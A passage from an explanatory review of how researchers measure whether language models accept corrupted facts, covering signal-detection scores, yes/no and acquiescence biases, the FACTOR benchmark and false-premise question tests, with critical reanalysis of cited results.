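| Model B | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.03 | +0.63 |

For A, *z*(0.95) is 1.645 and *z*(0.35) is −0.385, so *d′* is 1.645 + 0.385 = 2.03. For B, *z*(0.65) is 0.385 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, so *d′* is the same and *c* has the opposite sign. Both models also have the same limits on pair accuracy, 60% to 65%. But A accepts 35 of every 100 corrupted facts, while B accepts only 5. B also rejects 35 of every 100 true facts, while A rejects 5. Which model is more useful depends on how serious a missed error is and how common errors are. Moving either model's threshold to the midpoint would make it accept about 84.5% of true statements and 15.5% of false ones, and would raise its balanced accuracy to 84.5%.

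These formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to score people trying to identify AI teammates. With the correction, the *d′* for a perfect performance depends on the size of the test. A model that makes no mistakes on 50 true and 50 false statements gets a *d′* of about 4.7, and one that makes none on 500 of each gets about 6.2.

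The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread for true and false sentences. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models, using the probabilities they gave to their own right and wrong answers. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. When that happens, moving the threshold changes *d′* even if the evidence stays the same, so A and B might not be equally good. The ranking of models can also depend on the measure. Cacioli concludes that Mistral 7B discriminates better than Llama 3 8B on trivia because it scores higher, 1.97 against 1.39, on a version of *d′* that allows for unequal spreads. But Llama scores higher, 0.773 against 0.713, on the area under the curve, which makes no assumption about the spreads.

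A model's bias, *c*, can change with the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were AI-written and told them what share of the texts was. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the threshold toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while discrimination stayed roughly constant. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Evaluators who report *c* should therefore also report the prompt.

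### Agreement bias and wording

Agreement bias, or acquiescence bias, is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. People show it in surveys. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on legal texts by turning questions with two named answers, such as "valid" or "void", into yes-or-no questions. In English, the models then chose the answer equivalent to "no" 31% to 203% more often. When Braun asked whether they *disagreed* with a statement, four of the five still said "no" more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral question. Since "no" now meant agreement, they were favoring the word itself rather than disagreement. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

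Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, also found a moderate lean toward "no" in 12 open models, on sets where half the correct answers were "yes". To correct this, they average the log-probabilities that a model gives to "Yes" and "No" over about 100 labeled questions, then subtract those averages from its log-probabilities on later questions. On one set of reading questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. However, when they reused a correction on a different model or prompt, it gave at least 80% of the benefit of one made for that model and prompt in only about 10% of cases.

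Other tests found leanings both ways. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably". DeepSeek-R1 32B strongly favored "yes", and the small Gemma 4 E2B strongly favored "no". They scored each model by its accuracy on whichever answer it handled worse, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 0 and a coin-flipper gets 0.5. Only nine models beat 0.5, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.570. Qwen3 0.6B got 0.095 despite an overall accuracy of 54.8%. (These are logic questions, and Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the scores say little about how well current models judge facts when they can think first.)

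Small changes in wording had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of questions correctly when they used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Part of this gap comes from the wording itself, since "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. But the wording was less misleading in *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot fake citations, and GPT-5.1 still wrongly flagged 58.0% of genuine citations under the default prompt and 21.2% under a terser one. The ranking of the models barely changed. A false acceptance rate from a single prompt is therefore better evidence of how models rank than of how often they will fail.

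Just showing a model a claim can make it more confident that the claim is true. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked small models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but in a simulated social network Qwen3-4B's added up to 1.18 on average. A user's opinion can also influence the model, and *AssertBench* (2025) tests whether a model stands by a true claim when the user says the claim is false.

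When asked whether someone believes a statement, a model sometimes answers whether the statement is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but with belief verbs such as "think" and "suppose", the models were right only 48.3% of the time when X was false. Telling them not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%. An evaluator who wants a model to judge whether a sentence is true should therefore ask that directly, without asking what anyone thinks.

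A difference in accuracy between true and false statements can have more than one cause. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), GPT and GLM models judged true claims more accurately than false ones. The paper's explanation is that true claims are more likely to appear in the training data, but a tendency to answer "true" would also produce this pattern.

### What a rejection can mean

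A model may reject "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" because it knows that her 1911 prize was for chemistry, because it knows nothing about her prizes and the sentence looks unfamiliar, or because it knows the fact but rejects most statements out of caution. Testing the true version as well separates the first case from the other two, since an ignorant or cautious model may well reject both versions. A forced choice between the two versions can then separate ignorance from caution. Over many pairs, the cautious model will mostly pick the true sentence, while the ignorant one will be right about half the time.

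A model can also accept a corrupted fact out of ignorance. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is and assigns 60% confidence both to a birth in 1980 and to a birth in 1990. When they added up Qwen3-8B's confidence in ten candidate answers to each trivia question, the total was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly.

An "I don't know" option lets an uncertain model avoid guessing, but it complicates the score. Suppose a model is given 100 corrupted facts, rejects 60, accepts 10 and answers "I don't know" to 30. It has correctly rejected 60% of all the sentences, or 86% of those it judged true or false. Its false acceptance rate is likewise 10% or 14%. With three options and "I don't know" counted as wrong, random guessing scores 33% instead of 50%. Evaluators should report the shares of acceptances, rejections and "I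 don't know" answers, separately for true and false statements, because a model can lower *F* just by answering "I don't know" more often.

Offering an "Unknown" option also changes how models answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. The accuracy of three models fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and they chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. When Ling and colleagues removed "Unknown" and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right.

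They take this as evidence of bias, not inability. But guessing alone would give 50%, so a model that could solve about a third of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 66%. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) found that Llama 3.1 labeled nearly half of the factual claims "Not Enough Evidence" when it had only its own knowledge. That share doesn't show how many of those claims it could have judged.

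### Checking what the model knows first

Zhu and colleagues first give the model a knowledge check, which is a question about the true fact. If the model passes and then accepts the error, the evaluator concludes that it knew the fact and failed to use it.

That conclusion is wrong for a model that agrees with everything, because the evaluator records every corrupted fact the model accepts as a failure to use knowledge that the model may never have had. A model that guesses passes half the checks. The check also changes which facts each model is tested on. In the example above, the evaluator would test model A on the corrupted versions of 95% of the facts and model B on only 65%, probably with a larger share of easy ones.

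A two-sided check is harder to pass. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies the inner workings of models, keeps a matched pair only if the model leans toward "true" on the true sentence and "false" on the corrupted one. A model that always agrees fails this check every time, and one that guesses at random passes 25% of the time. If the test is whether the model rejects that same corrupted sentence, the check has already measured this, so the evaluator should use a different false version for the check or test the corrupted fact in another form, such as a false-premise question. An open question also works as a check, because a model can't name the prize Curie won in 1911 by agreeing. With any of these methods, different models may still be tested on different sets of facts, so evaluators should also report how many facts each model passed.

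### Counterfactual probing

Corrupted facts can also help to detect errors in a model's own writing. Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, splits a response into statements and has a language model write altered versions of each. Some change an entity, others a date, a number or the direction of a cause. For example, "World War II ended in 1945" becomes "World War II ended in 1944". The model then rates its confidence in the original statement *s* and in each altered version *c* in the set *C*(*s*), and the method averages the differences:

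$$\text{Sensitivity}(s) = \frac{1}{|C(s)|} \sum_{c \in C(s)} \left| \text{Conf}(s) - \text{Conf}(c) \right|$$

A model that knows the fact should rate one version much more confidently than the others, while a model that made the statement up should rate them all about equally. The method combines low sensitivity with the variance of the confidence ratings, and flags a statement as a hallucination when the result passes a threshold.

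Feng reports that the method scored an F1 of 0.816 on 100 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Comparing several responses to the same question scored 0.786, and relying on the model's stated confidence scored 0.721. The 0.03 lead over comparing responses is small for 100 pairs, and Feng tuned the method's thresholds to maximize F1 on TruthfulQA. Leaving out the versions that alter entities and attributes lowered F1 the most, to 0.774.

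A more basic problem is that the formula ignores which version the model prefers. If the model's confidence is 0.9 in the true statement and 0.2 in a false one, the sensitivity is 0.7. If the two values are swapped, the sensitivity is still 0.7, so a confident mistake gets the same score as knowledge. Feng's own example is confusing on this point. According to the text, the method flagged "The Nile is the longest river at 7,000 km" because of its minimal sensitivity, but a table gives that sensitivity as 0.72, the highest of the four examples.

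Feng also softens the flagged statements, for instance by changing "in 1945" to "around 1945", and reports that this reduces hallucination scores by 24.5%. The average score fell from 0.734 to 0.489, which is 0.245 points, or about a third. This score comes from the method itself, so the drop doesn't show that the statements became more accurate.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method accounts for which version the model prefers. They add up the model's confidence in a claim and its alternatives, and if the total exceeds 100%, they divide the confidence in the claim by that total. The model's 60% confidence in each of two birth years for Kang Ji-hwan becomes 50%, and 20% confidence in a claim whose alternative gets 90% becomes 18%. They then average the result with how often the model gives that answer when asked repeatedly. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.077 smaller than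 with the best rival method on the TriviaQA question set, and 0.092 smaller on the harder SimpleQA.

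## Does preferring the true version predict truthful writing?

A language model writes by choosing likely tokens one after another, so a model that assigns higher probability to true sentences than to false ones should write more true ones. Muhlgay and colleagues relied on this assumption when they built FACTOR (Factual Assessment via Corpus TransfORmation), a test they released in 2023 and published in 2024. They also checked the assumption by having people judge text written by two models. Those models are long out of date, but evaluators still use the test.

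### How FACTOR works

Each item consists of a text, the sentence that really comes next, and three false versions of that sentence. The evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to each of the four as a continuation of the text. The model is right if the true sentence has the highest mean log-probability per token:

$$c^{+} = \underset{c \,\in\, \{c^{+},\, c_1^{-},\, c_2^{-},\, c_3^{-}\}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|}$$

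Here *t* is the preceding text, *c⁺* is the true sentence, the three *c⁻* are the false ones, and |*c*| is a sentence's length in tokens. Taking the mean log-probability per token keeps short sentences from ranking higher just because they are short. Suppose the true sentence has 20 tokens and a total log-probability of −40, and a false one has 18 tokens and a total of −37.8. The true sentence ranks higher because its mean is −2.0 against −2.1, even though the false one is more probable overall. Random guessing scores 25%.

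To make the items, Muhlgay and colleagues took one sentence from each document, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. They then used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to write the false versions. They prompted it to describe each edit, such as changing "his" to "her", before writing the whole sentence, which encouraged small changes. They also requested several false versions at once, because these were more varied than versions requested one at a time.

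Each of five error types had its own prompt, and a program decided which types suited a given sentence. The table shows how each type changes a sentence about Donne, who became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985 after his term as Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands.

| Error type | What changes | Example | Share of Wikipedia set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | The subject or object | He became Queen's Representative instead of Chief Justice | 42.8% |
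| Predicate | The verb | He "declined the position" | 25.4% |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | 1985 becomes 1987 | 24.2% |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "He" becomes "she" | 4.4% |
| Link | The order or cause of events | "After" becomes "before" | 3.2% |

The first three types roughly correspond to changing an element of a factual tuple. The last two concern how statements connect to each other, which a single tuple can't represent.

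Two filters then removed bad candidates. The first was a model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. A false sentence passed if the probability of contradiction was above 0.6. That threshold would have removed 87.5% of the coreference errors, so Muhlgay and colleagues lowered it to 0.3 for them, which still removed 75%. The second filter checked fluency with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. A false sentence passed if its mean log-probability was no more than 0.2 below that of the original. If the logarithms are natural, its tokens were on average at least 82% as probable as the original's.

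Muhlgay and colleagues set both thresholds using just 40 samples they labeled by hand. In those samples, 96% of the sentences that passed the first filter were contradictory, but only 78% of those that passed the second were fluent and consistent. The fluency filter probably also made the test harder, because it removed the false sentences that a small language model would have rejected most easily.

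They built three sets, and people checked between 240 and 414 false sentences from each.

| Set | Source | Items | Actually false | Fluent | Self-consistent | Best score in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wikipedia | 2,994 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 58.0% |
| News-FACTOR | Reuters articles | 1,036 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 68.1% |
| Expert-FACTOR | Long answers to specialist questions | 236 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 83.8% | 55.9% |

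About one in eight of the false Wikipedia sentences contradicted itself. A model needs no information about a couple to reject a sentence in which they marry in 2010 and divorce in 2009.

### Scores and perplexity

Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 open models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 110 million to 66 billion parameters. None had been trained on the texts in the test. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and every model did best on the news set. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest this is because a news article covers one event, so the preceding text gives more clues about what comes next.

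Access to Wikipedia also raised the Wiki-FACTOR score of every GPT-Neo and OPT model in the comparison. After every eight tokens, a search program used the last 32 tokens to find a relevant passage and placed it in front of the text. The search left out the articles that the items came from.

Before FACTOR, researchers often judged such improvements by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

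$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but it covers every token, including commas and stock phrases, so a model can improve it by learning a style. FACTOR compares sentences that share most of their words, so its score depends more on the facts.

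Perplexity and FACTOR accuracy usually rank models in the same order, but not always. On Wikipedia text, GPT-J-6B had a slightly better perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 versus 7.6, where lower is better), yet it scored 53.5% on Wiki-FACTOR and OPT-66B scored 57.7%. Muhlgay and colleagues give a second example, with scores of 46.6% and 46.3%, but that is a difference of only about nine items out of 2,994.

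### What the models wrote

GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B were therefore a good pair for checking which measure better predicts truthful writing. Muhlgay and colleagues took pairs of true and false sentences from Wiki-FACTOR and gave each model the preceding text and the sentence up to the point where the two versions diverge. For example, if the false version said that Donne declined the post, the model continued from "After completing his term, he". People then judged whether the continuation was true, false or neutral about the altered fact.

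For each model, they used 100 pairs in which it had preferred the true sentence and 100 in which it had preferred the false one. Each model wrote three continuations per pair, for a total of 1,200. They discarded 14.5% because the text was malformed or the "false" sentence didn't contradict the true one.

| Model | Sentence it had preferred | Neutral | True | False | True share of relevant continuations |
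|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | True | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | False | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | True | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | False | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |

Muhlgay and colleagues weighted these results by how often each model preferred the true sentence across Wiki-FACTOR. After weighting, 38.8% of OPT-66B's relevant continuations were true, compared with 24.8% of GPT-J-6B's. OPT-66B also had the higher FACTOR score, but its perplexity was slightly worse. The researchers conclude that FACTOR is a better guide than perplexity to how truthfully a model writes.

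One comparison between two models is weak evidence for that conclusion, because even a random ranking has an even chance of being right. OPT-66B is also 11 times the size of GPT-J-6B, so ranking them by parameter count would have given the same order as FACTOR.

The difference in scores also explains little of the difference in writing. The published averages imply that GPT-J-6B preferred the true sentence in about 79% of pairs and OPT-66B in about 81%. (These figures are higher than the FACTOR scores because FACTOR requires the true sentence to beat three false ones.) If GPT-J-6B had matched OPT-66B's 81%, its share of true continuations would have risen by only about half a percentage point. Nearly all of the gap comes from cases where both models preferred the true sentence. In those cases, OPT-66B wrote the truth 46.6% of the time and GPT-J-6B 30.0%. If the discarded continuations were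 spread evenly, each of those figures is based on only about 100 relevant continuations and has a margin of error of at least nine percentage points.

More than half of the continuations (54.3% for OPT-66B and 59.5% for GPT-J-6B) didn't address the fact. Muhlgay and colleagues see this as a weakness of testing models by letting them write, since most of the text can't be used to check a chosen fact. It also limits the comparison to facts that the models happened to mention.

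The results within each model are more convincing. OPT-66B almost never wrote the truth when it had preferred the false sentence, and even when it had preferred the true one, it was wrong slightly more often than right. Failing an item was therefore a good predictor of false writing, but passing was a poor predictor of truthful writing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) contains a theorem that points the same way. Treat every answer to which the model gives more than a certain probability as one it considers valid. The model's rate of written errors, err, then has a lower limit that depends on err<sub>iiv</sub>, its error rate at sorting valid answers from invalid ones on an even mix of the two:

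$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{k}{K} - \delta$$

Here *k* is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, *K* is the smallest number of invalid ones, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is at the cutoff, which is a probability of 1/*K*. If both corrections are small, a model that sorts 10% of answers wrongly will write errors at least 20% of the time. The theorem sets no upper limit, so a model that sorts answers perfectly could still write many errors. (FACTOR compares four sentences instead of using a cutoff, so the theorem does not apply to its scores directly.)

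### Why a model can prefer the truth and still not write it

In FACTOR, the true sentence has only three competitors, but a model can choose any continuation when it writes. *Inside-Out* gives an example in which Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" got 0.012, and "Stellantis" and "BMW engines" got almost nothing. The model would get full marks on a test that offered only those last three answers, even though it would answer "BMW" about three times in four.

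With enough competing answers, this gap nearly disappears. *Inside-Out* drew 1,000 answers from a model for each question and added the correct answer if the model had never produced it. As expected, these added answers did not rank first by probability. But for 9% of questions, a classifier that used the model's internal state ranked one of these added answers above every wrong one. Some knowledge therefore appears neither in a model's writing nor in the probabilities that FACTOR uses.

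Another reason is that FACTOR scores the whole sentence, including the words after the altered part. Those words may fit the true version better and raise its average score. When a model is writing, it has to produce a name or date before it has generated any of the words that follow.

Similar gaps appear when evaluators test recognition with questions instead of probabilities. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on made-up facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models learned to judge whether an answer was correct before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. When a fact changed, the models wrote only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as true.

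Davidson and colleagues found signs of the same order of learning in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both recognize and produce the correct value for newer and more widely reported facts, but could only recognize it, or do neither, for older or less widely reported ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also reports that leading models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have much more trouble recalling them.

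Some apparent failures to write a fact are failures of format, though. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and found that its accuracy on general trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions barely changed. They read 300 answers that the grading program had newly marked wrong, and 77.3% were just too long or in the wrong format. Showing the model four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. Muhlgay and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge the continuations.

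### Objections to comparing probabilities

Dividing by length can favour long names, because once a model has written the first part of a long name, the rest is often easy to predict, which raises the average. In the Volvo example, "Volvo" was more probable than "BMW Group" (0.012 against 0.001), but after adjustment for length "BMW Group" scored slightly higher (0.114 against 0.110). FACTOR limits this effect by keeping its edits small. The average edit distance between true and false sentences is 2.3 in the Wikipedia set, although it is 4.0 in the expert set. Evaluators also have to apply the formula in the same way. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) averages over the preceding text and the sentence together, which can change which sentence scores highest when the sentences differ in length.

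A model may prefer FACTOR's true sentences for their style, because a person wrote them and a machine altered them to make the false ones. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword true sentences from FACTOR so that they meant the same but looked as different as possible from the preceding text. Accuracy dropped to around 30% on items that two search models had previously got right. But these models chose sentences by their similarity or relevance to the preceding text, not by their probability, so the result doesn't show that language models would do as badly. Repeating the experiment with ordinary language models would be a good test of FACTOR.

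Srey and colleagues reduce the effect of wording by comparing a sentence's probability after a factual prompt with its probability after a non-factual one. Word frequency and style should affect the probability in much the same way after either prompt, so most of their influence cancels out. Averaged over eight languages, this raised the AUROC from 0.644 for the sentence's probability alone to 0.689. But it reached only 0.581 in Hindi and 0.601 in Thai, and asking the model to choose between "True" and "False" did about as well on average, at 0.694.

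If the correct answer is an obscure town and the false one is Paris, a model may give Paris a higher probability because the name is more common, even though it could recognize the right answer if asked. The score then underestimates the model's knowledge. *Inside-Out* found that asking models whether an answer was correct revealed more knowledge than either raw or length-adjusted probabilities, for all three models and all four relations tested. The score may still correctly predict what the model writes, because the same preference for common names will affect its writing.

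Many commercial chat services don't report the probability of text that the user supplies, so evaluators can't run the original form of FACTOR on these services. They can show the model the four sentences and ask it to choose, but that measures the model's judgment rather than what it tends to write.

Evaluators can also grade a model's free answers, but the grade depends on the judge. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, had three models judge the same 817 answers, and they passed 61.1%, 50.6% and 39.4% of them. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five ways of training models to be more accurate. The choices of judge and evidence source each changed the results more than any of the training methods did. Ignoring true claims that were unrelated to the prompt lowered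 the longer answers' scores by 4 to 15 percentage points. FACTOR avoids both problems because it needs no judge and the evaluator chooses the facts.

### How researchers have used FACTOR since

Researchers now mostly use FACTOR to compare versions of a model. Wu and colleagues compared 12 search models with the language models they were made from. The language models typically scored 60% to 70%, and the search models 25% to 35%, not much better than guessing. Part of that drop may come from scoring the search models by similarity instead of probability. *FactReasoner* (2025) instead uses the news and expert sets to test models that decide whether one text supports or contradicts another.

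Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, report scores for ten open models, all released in 2023 or 2024. These five show the range:

| Model | Wiki-FACTOR | News-FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 72.1% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 75.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.4% | 67.7% |

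LLaMA-65B is the best of the five models on Wikipedia and the worst on news, so a single FACTOR score can't rank models for every subject. Muhlgay and colleagues chose texts that their models had not seen, but the newer models may have read some of the news articles in training.

Sakai and colleagues tested variants of DoLa, a method that chooses a model's next token by comparing the predictions of an early layer with those of the last layer and favoring tokens that have become more probable in between. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's Wiki-FACTOR score from 58.3% to 62.1%, but lowered LLaMA-65B's from 72.1% to 70.4% and Gemma-2-2B's from 52.4% to 40.4%. *LayerCake* (2025) tests a related method on the expert set.

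Sakai and colleagues did not test whether these changes carry over to free writing. Other evidence on DoLa is mixed. According to Sun, DoLa's inventors reported that it raised LLaMA-7B's score for truthful and informative written answers on TruthfulQA from 26.9% to 40.8%, so the two kinds of test agree for that model. But when Sun tried DoLa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, the best of seven settings scored one point below ordinary decoding on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Sun used a reimplementation of DoLa, and 200 questions are too few to rule out a small gain. Even so, a method that improves a base model's FACTOR score may do little for a chat model's answers, which need to be tested directly.

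## When do models accept a corrupted fact?

Models accept a corrupted fact more often when the replacement is closely connected with the subject, and when the task is something other than checking the fact. A model may answer "no" to "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" and still name a street when asked where in Liverpool he died. Telling the model to look for errors makes it accept fewer corrupted facts, but also makes it reject more true ones.

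### How close the replacement is

KG-FPQ, the 2024 test by Zhu and colleagues, starts with 14,860 true triples about art, people and places from a cleaned-up part of Wikidata. It changes only the object of each triple and compares six kinds of replacement. For (John Lennon, place of death, New York City), one replacement is Liverpool, which is also a city and is linked to Lennon in the graph. Another is the *Mona Lisa*, which is not a city and is not linked to Lennon.

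GPT-3.5 wrote a yes-or-no question from each true triple, and GPT-4 wrote an open one. A program then replaced the true object with each false one, which produced about 178,000 false-premise questions. The seven versions of a question, one true and six false, therefore differ only in the object.

Ten models answered the yes-or-no questions, and eight, all except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also answered the open ones. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted. A model was tested on the false versions of a fact only if it had answered yes to the true version. The table shows how often models rejected the error in the art questions. The third column averages the yes-or-no results of the eight models that answered both kinds of question, so it is directly comparable with the last column.

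| Replacement object | GPT-4, yes or no | Ten models, yes or no | Eight models, yes or no | Eight models, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, linked to the subject | 87.4% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 48.0% |
| Different type, linked to the subject | 96.3% | 82.9% | 80.8% | 48.2% |
| Same type, not linked | 97.7% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 52.9% |
| Different type, not linked | 98.8% | 87.9% | 86.1% | 54.9% |
| Same relation, not linked | 96.0% | 73.8% | 71.0% | 49.0% |
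| Different relation, not linked | 99.4% | 86.7% | 84.7% | 55.0% |

GPT-4 accepted 12.6% of false objects of the right type that were linked to the subject, but only 2.3% of those that were not linked. For questions about people, the figures were 21.7% and 5.9%. A likely reason is that the false object is often related to the subject in some other way. Lennon was born in Liverpool, for example, so a model that associates the two names without tracking how they are related may accept a false statement that contains both.

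The effect of a close link is probably larger than these figures suggest, because Zhu and colleagues count an object as linked if it is up to five steps away in the graph. Only 3,083 of the 14,860 linked objects of the right type, or 21%, are direct neighbors of the subject. On the art questions, most models made fewer mistakes as the number of steps increased.

In the test by Park and colleagues, by contrast, models mostly did at least as well on related replacements as on random ones. Some of the absurd statements in that test may have been hard to read, whereas KG-FPQ puts the absurd object in a question that otherwise makes sense. Unlike the test by Park and colleagues, KG-FPQ also left out facts that the model had rejected. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither team tested this.

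Some of the high scores in KG-FPQ come from a tendency to answer no. Llama2-13B-Chat rejected 87.6% to 98.8% of the false objects in the art questions, about as many as GPT-4. But it answered yes to only 19.1% of the true art questions, so its score covers less than a fifth of the facts. Baichuan2-13B-Chat, a Chinese model, tended to answer yes, affirming 90.2% of the true questions and rejecting only 41.4% of the most confusable false ones. Even GPT-4 affirmed only 64.9% of the true art questions.

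The models' strong leanings toward yes or no also make it hard to compare subjects. The models affirmed more true facts about people (70.8% on average) than about places (58.6%), but were better at rejecting false ones about places. Zhu and colleagues conclude that knowing more about a subject doesn't protect a model from false premises. That conclusion is weak, given these leanings and a sample of only three subjects.

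### Questions that take the error for granted

The eight models did much worse on open questions, which assume the corrupted fact, than when asked whether the fact was true. Qwen1.5-14B, for example, rejected 80.6% of the most confusable art objects when asked directly, but only 38.9% on open questions.

The kind of replacement also mattered less. Among the eight models, the easiest and hardest kinds were 20 percentage points apart on yes-or-no questions and only seven points apart on open ones. This suggests that the models often didn't check the premise at all. A model that was checking would surely notice that nobody can die in the *Mona Lisa* more often than it would notice that Lennon didn't die in Liverpool. (The grader was a small model that agreed with human labels 93% of the time, so some of the errors may be the grader's.)

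Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, ran similar tests on Gemini 3 Flash, a more recent Google model, and on several small open models. One of their test sets, Syn-QA², contains questions built from Wikidata triples in which an entity has been swapped, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Each false question has a true counterpart, so the test can measure how often a model accepts a false premise and how often it rejects a true one.

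| Model and setting | Missed the false premise | Wrongly rejected a true premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told to look for errors first | 5% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told to look for errors first, with web search | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 31% |

These percentages count only clear failures, where the answer ignored or repeated the false claim, or told the user that a true claim was false. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scores slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash in the first column, partly because it rejects more than a third of true premises (second column).

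The value of telling a model to look for errors depends on what share of questions contain one. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real ChatGPT users and judged that about 13% had a false premise. If Gemini's error rates on Syn-QA² applied to such questions, it would mishandle about 10 in 100 with the plain prompt (0.13 × 24% + 0.87 × 8%) and about 26 in 100 with the instruction (0.13 × 5% + 0.87 × 29%). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction helps only when more than about half of all questions have a false premise. Many false-premise tests contain at least that proportion, so an instruction that does harm in ordinary use can look useful on them.

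Wang and colleagues also asked Gemini whether the statement behind each question was true or false. Gemini rejected 92.3% of the false statements, although it had clearly corrected only 76% of the questions built on them, so it could probably have caught many of the errors it missed. But it also rejected 26% of the true statements. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak fact-checking, saying that the models tend to reject whatever they can't confirm. Syn-QA² concentrates on facts that people seldom ask about, which would make these mistaken rejections more common.

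The small models rejected true statements much more often. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 92.3% of the false statements, the same share as Gemini, but also 74% of the true ones.

However, small models tend to accept false premises in questions from real users. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) asked models directly whether each of 1,000 Reddit questions was sound, when half had a false premise. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84, so it judged nearly all the questions sound. Four of the five models had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67, and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B had 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A Reddit question may sound reasonable because a real person believed its premise. On bare statements about obscure entities, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward "false", so neither result alone describes how it treats false premises.

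Grading answers to false-premise questions also takes more than marking them right or wrong. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) gives 3 out of 5 to an answer that points out the false premise and then proceeds as if it were true, and 4 to an answer that corrects the premise but doesn't answer the corrected question. *MultiHoax* (2025), whose questions require a model to combine several facts, offers "I do not know" as one of four choices. A model that chooses it gets credit only if it then explains that the premise is false, because a model could also choose "I do not know" out of ignorance.

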